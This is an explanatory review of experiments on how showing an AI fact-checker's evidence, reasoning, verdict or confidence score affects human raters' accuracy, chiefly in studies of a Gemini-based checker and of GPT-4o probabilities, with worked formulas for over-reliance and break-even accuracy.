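# Showing or withholding an AI's verdict and confidence when people check facts

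## What a fact-checker can be shown, and how the effect is measured

Fact-checking means finding out whether a statement is true. AI systems can now do large parts of this work. They split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, pick out passages, reason from them and reach a conclusion, and some attach a probability to that conclusion. A person often still makes the final judgment, so someone has to decide how much of the AI's work to show that person, and when. Showing the AI's conclusion can help a person who would have been wrong alone if it is correct, or mislead one who would have been right if it is mistaken, and the designer of the screen does not know in advance whether it will be correct.

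### The layers of an AI fact-check

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample screen from the assistant Google DeepMind used to test ways of checking sentences written by its chatbot, Gemini. The claim being checked is that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C.

The search results are at the bottom of the screen. The AI issued two queries, one about strawberries and one about the recommended daily amount of vitamin C. A query typically returns around five web pages, each with a link and a snippet. The AI also selected three quotations, shown above the results, which it copied word for word from the snippets because they seemed most relevant. According to an article on berries, fresh strawberries contain 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g. A nutrition page gives an adult's daily need as 40 mg, and a US Department of Agriculture database lists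 58.8 mg per 100 g.

The next layer is the reasoning. The AI splits the statement into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs, and uses the quotations to argue for each. For the second, it compares 58.8 mg with 40 mg and concludes that strawberries are a good source. It leaves out the range in the first quotation, whose lower end would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The omission probably doesn't matter here, but a person who reads the reasoning first may never look for the disagreement between the figures, which a person with only the quotations has to notice and interpret themselves.

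The verdict comes next. It is the AI's label for the whole statement ("Accurate"), and it appears with a confidence score ("high (95%)"). An evidence-only display shows only search results or quotations, with no reasoning, verdict or confidence score. The AI still has some influence over this display because it wrote the search queries and chose the passages.

Labels on the evidence show fact-checkers part of the AI's judgment without its overall verdict, but they can mislead too. In *Believe it or not*, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) built a fact-checking screen that listed news articles about a claim and marked each one with the AI's guess at whether it supported or denied the claim. They randomly assigned 113 online workers to see the articles with or without the AI's marks, which also rated each source's reputation. The more wrong guesses about the articles a participant saw,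 the larger the participant's error (p = 0.014). Correct guesses seemed to help, though the effect was smaller and less certain (p = 0.064). Participants had not yet seen an overall verdict when these effects appeared. The experiment used only five claims, and on two of them the AI had misclassified at least 80% of the articles. One of the two was a false story about Tiger Woods, whose name the AI had learned to treat as a sign that an article supported a claim.

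A confidence score can be the probability that a claim is true or the probability that the AI's verdict is right, and the two are easy to confuse. The screen by Nguyen and colleagues showed the probability that the claim is true, so a low number meant "probably false". The Google DeepMind score is the probability that the verdict is right, whatever the verdict is. Its makers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, took the majority verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the score, which therefore never falls below 50%.

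Either kind of score can be well or badly calibrated. When a score is well calibrated, stated probabilities match frequencies, so 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. An AI that is right on 69% of items and attaches 69% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a checker decide which verdicts to doubt. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that was right on 68.9% of a mixed set of questions, some of them factual. Its confidence scores were distributed in much the same way for right and wrong answers. This makes selective automation less effective, since that practice accepts the AI's verdict without review when its confidence is high and sends the rest to people.

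### How a verdict changes a judgment

The simplest way an AI's verdict can affect a checker's judgment is by providing information. Suppose a checker gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, and an AI that is right on 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones calls it true. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the checker's, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), about 63%, so the checker should now judge the claim true. This policy will produce mistakes on some claims, but it is still the right one for someone who knows nothing more, so a person who makes an error by following an AI has not necessarily reasoned badly.

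A verdict can also act as an anchor, a first number or answer that people adjust too little when they make a later judgment. Someone who reads "Accurate" before reading the quotations starts from that verdict and needs a reason to move away from it. Once the checker learns that the verdict's source is unreliable, the verdict should lose its influence as information, but it may still influence them as an anchor.

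A verdict can also make checking seem unnecessary, because the sources appear to have been checked already. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh effort and time against accuracy or pay when they choose whether to do a task themselves, verify the AI's answer, or simply rely on it. They tend to choose the option that seems most worthwhile. On this account, people would accept more wrong answers when checking is laborious, and fewer when an explanation makes the error easy to see or when a correct answer pays well.

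The evidence for the account comes from mazes rather than fact-checking. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the right one of four exits with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. In the hardest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the AI's proposed path was drawn on the maze, because they could see a wrong path run through a wall. Spelling the path out in words ("left, up, right") made no detectable difference. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents a maze also reduced the number of wrong exits people accepted. Few factual claims come with anything as quick to check as a line through a wall, so these results support the account better than they support any particular remedy in fact-checking.

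In practice the three effects are hard to tell apart, because each moves the person's answer towards the verdict. Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's verdict weakens the anchor, but it also makes them do some of the work they might have skipped.

### Why average accuracy hides the effect

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is failing to use it when it is right. An experiment that reports only final accuracy, meaning how often people were correct in the end, can miss both. Final accuracy is still the most common measure in the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, 16 of which report it.

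Let q be the AI's accuracy, r the accuracy of the people on items that the AI gets right, and w their accuracy on items that it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is

A = q·r + (1 − q)·w

In an invented example, an AI judges 100 claims and gets 80 right, so q = 0.8. Three groups of people judge the same claims, one without help, one with the AI's verdict and one with an evidence-only display.

| Correct answers | AI right (80 claims) | AI wrong (20 claims) | All 100 |
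|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 72 |
| Verdict display | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78 |
| Evidence-only display | 64 (80%) | 14 (70%) | 78 |

The two displays tie on average. But the verdict group gained twelve correct answers where the AI was right and lost six where the AI was wrong, which is over-reliance. The evidence-only group gained slightly in both cases, but it under-relied on the AI, getting 16 claims wrong that the AI had judged correctly.

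Complementarity means that people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Neither group achieves it, because both score below the 80 that the AI scores alone. To beat the AI, people must correct more of its errors than they add of their own. The verdict group corrected 6 errors and added 8, and the evidence-only group corrected 14 and added 16.

Two displays with equal average accuracy can also produce different results when several people judge each claim and the majority decides. Suppose everyone in a group has the same chance of being right on every claim in a column, and that they err independently. Where the AI is wrong, each person has a 30% chance of being right with the verdict display and a 70% chance with evidence only. A majority of five would then be right 16% of the time with the verdict display and 84% with evidence only. Over all 100 claims, the majorities would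 score about 83 and 92 respectively, because voting tends to remove scattered errors and reinforce shared ones. The actual gap would be smaller, since claims differ in difficulty and people share misconceptions.

On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Weighted by the AI's accuracy, the two gains add up to the overall rise of 9.9 points (0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3). Two thirds of that rise came from the minority of questions that the AI had answered correctly, so the help did little to make people better at catching its mistakes.

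The same formula settles when a verdict display (V) beats an evidence-only display (E). The difference between their averages is

AV − AE = q·(rV − rE) − (1 − q)·(wE − wV)

The first term is what the verdict gains on items the AI gets right, and the second is what it costs on the others. Setting the difference to zero and solving for q gives the break-even accuracy:

q* = (wE − wV) / [(wE − wV) + (rV − rE)]

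In the invented case, showing the verdict lowers accuracy by 40 points where the AI is wrong and raises it by 10 where the AI is right, so q* = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The two displays tied because the AI was right on 80 of the 100 claims. If it were right on 90, people would judge 84 claims correctly with the verdict display and 79 with the other. If it were right on 60, the figures would be 66 and 76.

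The formula assumes that showing the verdict helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. If it helps in both cases, or hurts in both, there is no break-even point. The formula also holds r and w fixed while q changes, which is a simplification. People who learn that an AI has improved will probably rely on it more, and the errors that remain may be the hardest to spot. The relevant q is the AI's accuracy on the items that people actually see. Under selective automation, that can be far below its overall accuracy (in the Google DeepMind experiments, 60.5% on the low-confidence items against 87.7% overall), so a verdict display that helps across all claims may do harm on the ones left for people.

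### Measuring over-reliance

Raees and Papangelis found no consensus among their 22 studies on how to measure over-reliance. The simplest measure, used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. On true-or-false questions, however, someone who guesses at random will agree with about half of the wrong verdicts. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits partly for this reason, since guessing would then lead to only 25% agreement.

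People can make the same mistakes as the AI without relying on it, just as coin tosses can match its verdicts. In the invented case, the verdict group agreed with 14 of the AI's 20 errors, or 70%. But the people without any AI gave the same wrong answer on 8 of the 20, or 40%, without seeing its verdicts. Raees and Papangelis show that the traditional scheme counts someone as over-reliant if they start out wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong, even though the advice didn't change their answer.

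Counting switches avoids part of this. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the system's answer. It also uses two measures to separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the AI's answer among those who began wrong when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their answer among those who began right when the AI was wrong. All three measures require a human-first workflow, in which the person records a judgment, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. They can't be used in an AI-first workflow, where the person sees the AI's answer before making any judgment, because there is no initial judgment to compare with the final one. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used a human-first procedure.

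Even when people's first answers are recorded, the difficulty of the question affects how often they switch. People are less sure of their answers to hard questions, and some would change them on a second look without any AI. A high switch rate on the AI's errors may therefore mean that the AI is persuasive, or that its errors fall on questions people were already unsure about.

The last measure is how much less accurate people are than an unassisted group on the items the AI gets wrong. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the display and compare w between the two groups. Both groups check the same items, so the difference in w comes from the display and not from the items' difficulty. In the invented case, showing the verdict lowers w from 60% to 30%. This 30-point loss is less than half of what the 70% agreement rate suggested.

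Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance in this way. On low-confidence items, raters who saw nothing from the AI scored 71.3% where it was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, so the AI's mistakes fell on sentences that were harder for people too. Without this control group, a similar ten-point drop among assisted raters would have seemed to be caused by the AI.

This measure also has weaknesses. It gives a net figure, so a display that helps some people and misleads as many others appears harmless. It also sorts items by whether the AI's final verdict was right. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI may have found sound evidence and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so showing only the evidence can help people on items that count as AI errors. Finally, a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to measure with. Checking 100 claims yields 20 errors at 80% accuracy and only five at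 95%.

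## Ten versions of an AI assistant for checking Gemini's sentences

The checker that Jain and colleagues built gave the right verdict on 87.7% of their test sentences and made about 236 mistakes. Nearly half of the mistakes were in the 15% of sentences with the lowest confidence scores. Under selective automation, people would judge these low-confidence sentences, so the researchers used them to test what those people should see.

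In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), one of the two lead researchers, said they hoped to avoid a gain in average accuracy that hides harm on the items the AI gets wrong. Her team was trying remedies such as leaving out the verdict or showing arguments for both verdicts, but she had no results to report yet.

### The sentences and the checker

The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the product was still called Bard. Raters saw the user's question and the whole answer, with one sentence picked out for checking. In an example the researchers made up to represent the set, someone asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater has to read the earlier part of the answer to find out that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

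Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was true, and the majority view became its "golden label", the answer the researchers used to score everyone else in the experiments. The researchers dropped any sentence that even one of the three thought needed no checking. They reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. Some errors must remain, though, probably mostly in sentences that were also hard for the AI, so a few of the AI's "mistakes" may be mistakes in the labels.

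A sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate. A claim counts as accurate if no reputable source contradicts it, and an opinion does if it is reasonable and widely held. Raters could also call a sentence unsupported or disputed, both of which the analysis treated as inaccurate. If they said they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, the analysis always scored that answer as wrong. A display could therefore raise measured accuracy just by making people more willing to give a verdict, since even a guess is sometimes right.

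The checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. The writers followed the steps the AI would learn, from splitting the sentence into claims to giving a verdict. Software rejected a fact-check if a quotation didn't match the search results word for word or if an explanation had no source.

The AI checked each sentence 50 times. On average, about 33 of those runs passed the format check, and the agreement among them determined the confidence score. Raters saw only one run. To choose it, the researchers trained a second model on people's preferences between pairs of fact-checks, then showed the run it scored highest among those that agreed with the majority. So when the AI was wrong, raters saw the most appealing of its wrong fact-checks. That probably made its errors harder to catch than if the run had been picked at random, though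 no condition tested this.

### Which sentences went to people

In the first wave of the study, people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, judged the sentences without the AI. They could search the web, as could everyone in the later experiments, so "unassisted" here means having a search engine but no AI fact-check. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, well below the AI.

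But unassisted raters were more accurate than the AI on sentences with low confidence scores. The researchers settled on a threshold of 0.62, which left 280 sentences for people. On these, the raters scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. The raters' score appears to be based on a majority vote of several raters per sentence. Replacing the AI's answers with the raters' on these 280 of the 1,918 sentences raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%, which matches the figure Jain and colleagues report for selective automation with majority votes. The same arithmetic puts the AI's accuracy at about 92% on the 1,638 sentences above the threshold.

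The researchers chose 0.62 using the same data they then used to measure the gain, which they name as a key limitation. A threshold picked because it worked best on one set of sentences will usually work a little less well on another. A later wave of ratings offers some reassurance, since 0.62 again came out best for individual raters and 0.70 for majority votes. But that wave used the same sentences and AI outputs, so it tested the threshold only on new human answers.

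In a follow-up that Jain also led, Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on 40% of the questions and measured the result on the other 60%. Selective automation raised the AI's accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 68.9% to 69.3%. We can't tell from this how much of the earlier 1.6-point gain came from choosing the threshold on the test data, because the tasks and the AI were different and the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. There was also less to gain, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions.

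### What the raters saw

For the second wave, Jain and colleagues divided a pool of Prolific raters into ten non-overlapping groups and gave each group a different display. Each group averaged 72 people, who each rated about 36 sentences. The sentences came from the 611 with confidence scores of 0.75 or lower, but the main results concern the 280 at or below 0.62, which received roughly a thousand ratings per condition.

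The AI's material appeared in a blue box above the sentence and the rating scale, so every assisted condition used an AI-first workflow. The experiment varied what people saw without testing different timings.

The researchers also warned participants repeatedly. They explained in an introduction that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, added a caution to the box that its contents might mislead, and showed the words "could be incorrect" with the verdict. Any over-reliance in the results occurred despite these warnings.

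In the table, "better" and "worse" mean the difference from unassisted raters was significant at the 5% level, and "no clear change" means it was not. Every display with quotations also included the search results.

| Shown to the rater | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong | All 280 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7%, no clear change |
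| Search results and quotations | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change | 73.3%, better |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence score | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86%, better | Worse | 69.8%, no clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84%, better | Worse | No clear change |
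| Verdict only | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Two opposed fact-checks | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9%, no clear change |

One version must have shown reasoning and a confidence score but no verdict. This is inferred by elimination from the description of the design, because the discussion of the results never covers that version separately.

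A few of the published figures conflict. The caption to the chart of these results gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, while the statistical appendix gives 67.3%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because individuals were 71.3% accurate on items the AI got right and 61.5% accurate on items it got wrong, and weighting these by the AI's accuracy produces 67.4%. (The first-wave majority vote on all 280 items was also 71.3% accurate, but only by coincidence.) Jain and colleagues also give two figures for the majority vote of unassisted raters, 80.6% and 84.7%. These may differ because the number of ratings per sentence varied between their analyses, and larger panels tend to vote more accurately.

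### Evidence without a verdict

Of the nine assisted displays, only search results with quotations raised average accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). This version is called the "evidence-only display" below. With it, accuracy rose 8 percentage points where the AI's hidden verdict was right (p = .009) and 2.5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

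When the two gains are weighted by the AI's accuracy, more than four fifths of the improvement comes from items the AI judged correctly. The quotations did little to help people when the AI was wrong. Their advantage was letting people benefit from the AI's research without detectable harm in those cases.

The search results alone made almost no difference. Raters could run their own searches, so a list of results may not have saved them much work, whereas the quotations narrowed the reading to a few sentences. This suggests that the AI helped mainly by selecting passages, but the 4.6-point difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

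The case for the evidence-only display is weaker than a p-value of .023 makes it look. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unassisted group and report no correction for the number of comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 37% of the time. The actual tests aren't fully independent because they share a control group. The simplest correction divides .05 by nine, which lowers the threshold to about .0056. Neither the overall gain nor the gain on items the AI got right has a p-value below that threshold.

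The evidence-only display did significantly better than a verdict with a confidence score (p = .043) and the two opposed fact-checks (p = .003). It did not differ significantly from the other six displays (all p-values above .111), including reasoning with a verdict, which it led by 3.5 points.

More than a year before the paper appeared, Bridgers publicly described looking separately at items where the AI was right and items where it was wrong. She said her team hoped people would do better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. It therefore seems unlikely that the team split the items this way to search for a result after the main comparison disappointed.

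### Verdicts that came with reasons

When the display added reasoning and a verdict to the quotations, people were right on 86% of the items the AI had judged correctly, the highest figure in the experiment. On the items it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than people without help.

How much worse can be worked out from the other figures. Overall accuracy with this display was 69.8%, and the AI was right on 60.5% of the items. If w is people's accuracy where the AI was wrong, then

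0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × w = 69.8

which gives w ≈ 45%. This is arithmetic from rounded figures, but the regression behind the paper's chart of accuracy by AI correctness supports it. Applying its coefficient for this display (−0.768 on the log-odds scale) to the unassisted 61.5% gives about 43%. So the display cost people some 16 to 19 points on the AI's errors. On a question with two possible answers they did worse than a coin would have, even though they could search the web and had been told to be critical.

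Adding the confidence score to this display changed little. Accuracy was 84% where the AI was right and, by the same conversion from the regression, about 46% where it was wrong. Yet the score was never above 62% on these sentences, and the instructions told participants they could read it as the likelihood that the AI's rating was right. Taken literally, that made the verdict only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. By the Bayesian reasoning of the previous section, a person who is right 67% of the time and disagrees with an AI that is right 60% of the time should keep their own answer, provided the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. Perhaps participants didn't know how accurate they were. They may also have found a page of reasons with sources more persuasive than a low confidence score.

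The harm from these two displays is the best-supported finding of the second wave. Both p-values are below .001, so both results would remain significant after correcting for nine comparisons. The finding that evidence alone helps has much weaker support.

The results for bare verdicts are less clear. Showing a verdict with a confidence score lowered accuracy on the AI's errors to about 53%, by the same conversion (p = .042). The drop for a verdict alone was not significant at the 5% level. Jain and colleagues conclude that people tend to over-rely when a verdict comes with reasons or a confidence score. But the coefficient for the verdict with a score was −0.356, and the displays that narrowly missed significance, including the bare verdict, had coefficients as low as −0.343. Chance can determine which of such similar effects reach significance. The experiment is therefore not good evidence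 that a bare verdict is safe, or that adding the confidence score caused the harm.

Showing the AI's reasoning without its verdict did not clearly solve the problem either. People who saw these displays also scored lower than unassisted raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, though not significantly. Readers can usually tell from an explanation which verdict it supports.

### Two opposed fact-checks

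In the debate condition, raters saw two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Neither included a confidence score or a rebuttal of the other. The idea comes from research on AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. Because the two fact-checks disagree, a rater can't simply adopt the AI's answer.

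This prevented detectable over-reliance. People did about as well as unassisted raters when the AI's majority verdict was wrong, but no better than them when it was right. Their overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of the ten conditions, though not significantly below the unassisted 67.3%. Earlier studies of contrasting explanations similarly found less over-reliance but more under-reliance.

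The condition was a weak test of debate. The researchers picked the AI's highest-scoring ordinary run for each verdict rather than training it to argue for an assigned side. This was feasible because the runs on these sentences were often almost evenly split. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display. Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it, and accuracy was close to the unassisted level on both kinds of item, which fits that explanation. A debate in which each side had to address the other's best quotation might do better, or it might only add reading time.

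### When showing the verdict would pay

The evidence-only display did better on average here, but the AI was right on only 60.5% of these items. The break-even formula from the previous section estimates how accurate an AI would have to be before the display with reasoning and a verdict caught up:

q* = (64.0 − 45.0) / [(64.0 − 45.0) + (86 − 79.3)] = 19.0 / 25.7 ≈ 0.74

On this estimate, people would do better with the verdict and its reasons when accuracy is above about 74%, and with the evidence alone when it is lower. Jain and colleagues do not report this figure, which comes from applying the formula to the published results.

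The break-even accuracy is a rough figure. Using the regression's 43% instead of 45% changes it to 76%. The verdict display's 6.7-point advantage on items the AI got right is a larger source of uncertainty, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. A sampling error of about three points would be typical for groups of this size. If the true advantage were three points smaller, the break-even accuracy would be about 84%, and if it were three points larger, about 66%.

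The estimate also assumes that reliance is constant, but people may find an error more convincing when nearly all of the AI's runs agree on it than when the runs split. If people's accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong fell to 30% with the verdict display and nothing else changed, the break-even would rise to about 84%. However, greater reliance would also help people on the items the AI gets right, which would lower the break-even.

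Jain and colleagues note that, in the experiments, some of the other displays did better than the evidence-only one on sentences with higher confidence scores, where the AI is more often right. The formula predicts a difference in this direction, but the observation doesn't confirm the figure of 74%.

On those same sentences, however, the AI alone was more accurate than people with any display. If the formula's reliance rates held across the whole test set, where the AI scored 87.7%, people would score about 81% with the verdict and reasoning and about 77% with evidence only. The verdict display would be the better of the two, but the most accurate policy would still be to leave most of the sentences to the AI. The researchers tried using different displays for different levels of AI confidence, but this did no better than combining the AI with a single display. The estimate is more useful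 where a person has to judge every statement, because a display then has to be chosen.

### Adding people's answers to the AI's

Jain and colleagues also wanted to know how accurate the checks could be if the AI's verdict stood when its confidence was above the threshold and a majority vote of people decided the rest. The second wave had produced too few ratings per sentence for useful votes, so they ran the evidence-only display again with 264 people. On the 280 low-confidence items, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority was right 84.5% of the time.

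With these votes, selective automation reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences. The AI alone scored 87.7%, and the AI combined with unassisted votes from the first wave scored 89.3%. Adding unassisted people meant that about 30 more sentences were judged correctly (p = .012), and giving people evidence added nearly 40 more (p = .001). Both gains were statistically significant. This is complementarity by the definition used here, because the combination was more accurate than the AI alone, and the AI was more accurate than people without it.

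It is uncertain how much of the second step is due to the display. The unassisted votes came from the first wave, when the task was new to the raters. The evidence-only votes came from a later run open to everyone who had taken part before, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have made those votes more accurate. A third wave removed this difference by running the conditions over the same period with the same pool of raters, who were by then more experienced. Selective automation then scored 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with evidence-only votes, a lead of 0.2 points compared with 2 points before.

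The third wave also bears on the argument in the previous section that voting cancels scattered errors and reinforces shared ones. Working backwards from the combined scores gives the accuracy of the majority votes on the 280 items, to within about a point:

| Third wave, 280 low-confidence items | Individuals | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 74.1% | About 78% |
| Search results and quotations | About 76% | About 80% |
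| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 70.0% | About 69% |

Voting added about four points for people without help and for people with evidence, but nothing for those who saw the full fact-check. Each sentence had fewer than four ratings on average, and the figures marked "about" are derived from published totals. Still, we would expect this result if people who saw the full fact-check tended to make the same mistakes. Paying several raters per sentence and showing them all the AI's verdict would add very little information.

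### Paying for accuracy, and the time it takes

Higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. In three conditions, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

The bonus made no detectable difference to accuracy on the low-confidence items. Unassisted accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it (p = .302), while accuracy with the evidence-only display was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it (p = .749). Raters shown reasoning and a verdict also did slightly, but not significantly, worse with the bonus. Among raters offered the bonus, accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the evidence-only display than with no assistance, but this difference was not significant (p = .348). This is a second reason for caution about the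 original 6-point gain, though a single comparison of this size could easily miss a real effect.

The bonus may have had less effect because of how it was awarded. In the mazes, every correct answer earned money. Here a rater received either the whole bonus or nothing, and average accuracy on the hard sentences was far below the 80% required. Someone who expected to miss the target had little reason to try harder. Trying harder may also not have helped with these sentences, since a person can read a source for ten minutes and still misjudge it. The assisted bonus conditions ran a week later than the unassisted one, with different people, so small differences between them mean little.

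Human checking takes time whichever display people see. Across the ten conditions of the second wave, raters completed an average of 14.2 sentences per hour, or about one every four minutes. In the later evidence-only run, the rate was 14.8. Reading the quotations showed no sign of slowing people down, but that run included experienced raters, so it can't show that the quotations saved time either. At these rates, rating each of the 280 low-confidence items once takes about 20 hours, and rating each of the 1,918 sentences once takes about 135, not counting second opinions for a vote.

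### When the raters had practised

The third wave was much larger than the second, with an average of 471 people in each of four conditions. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, compared with 75.1% in the first wave.

The evidence-only display gave these raters no significant benefit. On the low-confidence items, people with no help from the AI now scored 74.1%, about the same as second-wave raters who had seen the quotations. Perhaps the quotations had given beginners the passages that experienced raters find for themselves. If so, an evidence-only display is most useful to people who are new to checking, and the benefit would fade at a company that employs the same raters for months.

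The full fact-check, with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now lowered average accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). Reasoning and a verdict without the confidence score did not significantly change accuracy.

Accuracy with the full fact-check had been about 69% in the second wave, as estimated from raters' results when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. It therefore barely changed between the waves, while unassisted accuracy rose by almost seven points. The display had slightly raised the accuracy of weaker raters and now lowered that of stronger ones to about the same level. This pattern would be expected if many raters followed the AI and their own skill had little effect on their answers.

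Practice is only one possible reason for the change. People who do badly at a task, or dislike it, are more likely to leave, so those who remained may have been better from the start. Jain and colleagues did not assign anyone to practise. An experiment that trained a random half of new raters before showing them the displays could separate the effect of practice from the effect of weaker raters leaving.

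## Showing, simplifying or hiding the AI's probability

Jain and colleagues always showed the confidence score next to a verdict or some reasoning, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the number. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested a confidence score on its own, without passages, reasoning or a separate verdict. The score was the AI's probability that the statement is true. When people judged every statement, the researchers compared showing the exact probability, reducing it to three levels and hiding it. They compared only showing and hiding it when the AI settled the statements on which it had high confidence. The experiments ran in July and September 2024, and an August 2026 revision adds estimates for a much stronger AI.

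### One number and a search link

The statements come from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia text and tables, and other annotators then checked them against Wikipedia. The researchers removed statements with bad grammar, too little evidence or an answer that changes over time, such as someone's age. That left 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% are true.

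The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, working without internet access. The researchers asked it "True or False" about each statement and recorded the probability it gave to "true" and to "false" as its next word. To calibrate these raw scores, they sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

Participants on Prolific saw a statement, the AI's probability, a link to a Google search and a slider for giving their own probability. A probability above 50% counted as a verdict of "true". After each answer, they learned whether the statement was true. The AI retrieved no evidence, so people who didn't see its probability had to do all the searching themselves, which makes this condition quite different from the evidence-only display.

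The instructions explained that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, and a quiz checked that people had understood. People earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another $20.

In July, 1,501 people rated 30 statements each, always with the AI's exact probability on the screen. They spent 47 seconds on each statement and said they had used outside sources for 64% of them. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had copied the AI. They did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others, so on average their searching seems to have added almost no accuracy.

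### Human accuracy at each probability

The researchers estimated a curve, V(x), which is the share of statements people judge correctly when the screen shows the probability x. They compared it with max{x, 1 − x}, the accuracy of someone who simply follows the AI. If the AI gives a statement an 81% chance of being true, a follower says "true" and is right 81% of the time. If it gives 24%, a follower says "false" and is right 76% of the time.

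| AI's probability that the statement is true | People who see it, V(x) | Following the AI, max{x, 1 − x} | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | People |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

Of these three cases, only the middle one should go to a person. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. At 50%, where the AI is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. So the AI's answer should stand once it is about 67% sure of "false" or 69% sure of "true". Jain and colleagues found a similar cut-off, 62%, with a different AI and different sentences.

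Someone who combined both sources of information perfectly would never fall below the benchmark, because they could always copy the AI. The shortfalls at 24% and 81% therefore mean that people under-relied on the AI when it was confident. In the previous section, by contrast, raters too readily followed verdicts that came with reasons. The difference may be that a bare number gives people no argument to be persuaded by.

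### Why the shape of the curve matters

V(x) can also be used to predict whether hiding the probability would help. Suppose that, of 100 statements, 42 have a 24% probability of being true and 58 have an 81% probability, so that on average 57% are true. One screen shows the probability for each statement, while another shows only that 57% of the statements are true.

| What the screen shows | Correct on the 42 unlikely statements | Correct on the 58 likely statements | Correct on all 100 |
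|---|---|---|---|
| Each statement's own probability | 73% | 79% | 76 |
| The average, 57%, every time | – | – | 64 |

The second row uses the curve's value at 57%. Hiding the separate probabilities costs twelve correct answers.

A curve is convex if this holds for every such mixture, or at least if hiding never wins. For any two probabilities x and y, and any share w of statements with the probability x,

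V(w·x + (1 − w)·y) ≤ w·V(x) + (1 − w)·V(y)

The left side is people's accuracy when they see only the average probability, and the right side is their accuracy when they see each probability. Any honest way of blurring the AI's probabilities replaces some of them with their average. If V is convex, blurring can't raise accuracy, so the best screen shows the exact probability.

Convexity would hold if people used information well, since they could always ignore a number that didn't help. But it can fail if the number affects how hard they work. Suppose people who saw 57% searched carefully enough to be right 80% of the time, while people who saw 24% or 81% hardly searched and did no better than in the table. Hiding the separate probabilities would then give 80 correct answers instead of 76.

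The July data showed no sign of this. The estimated curve was roughly convex, and a test did not reject convexity (p = .96).

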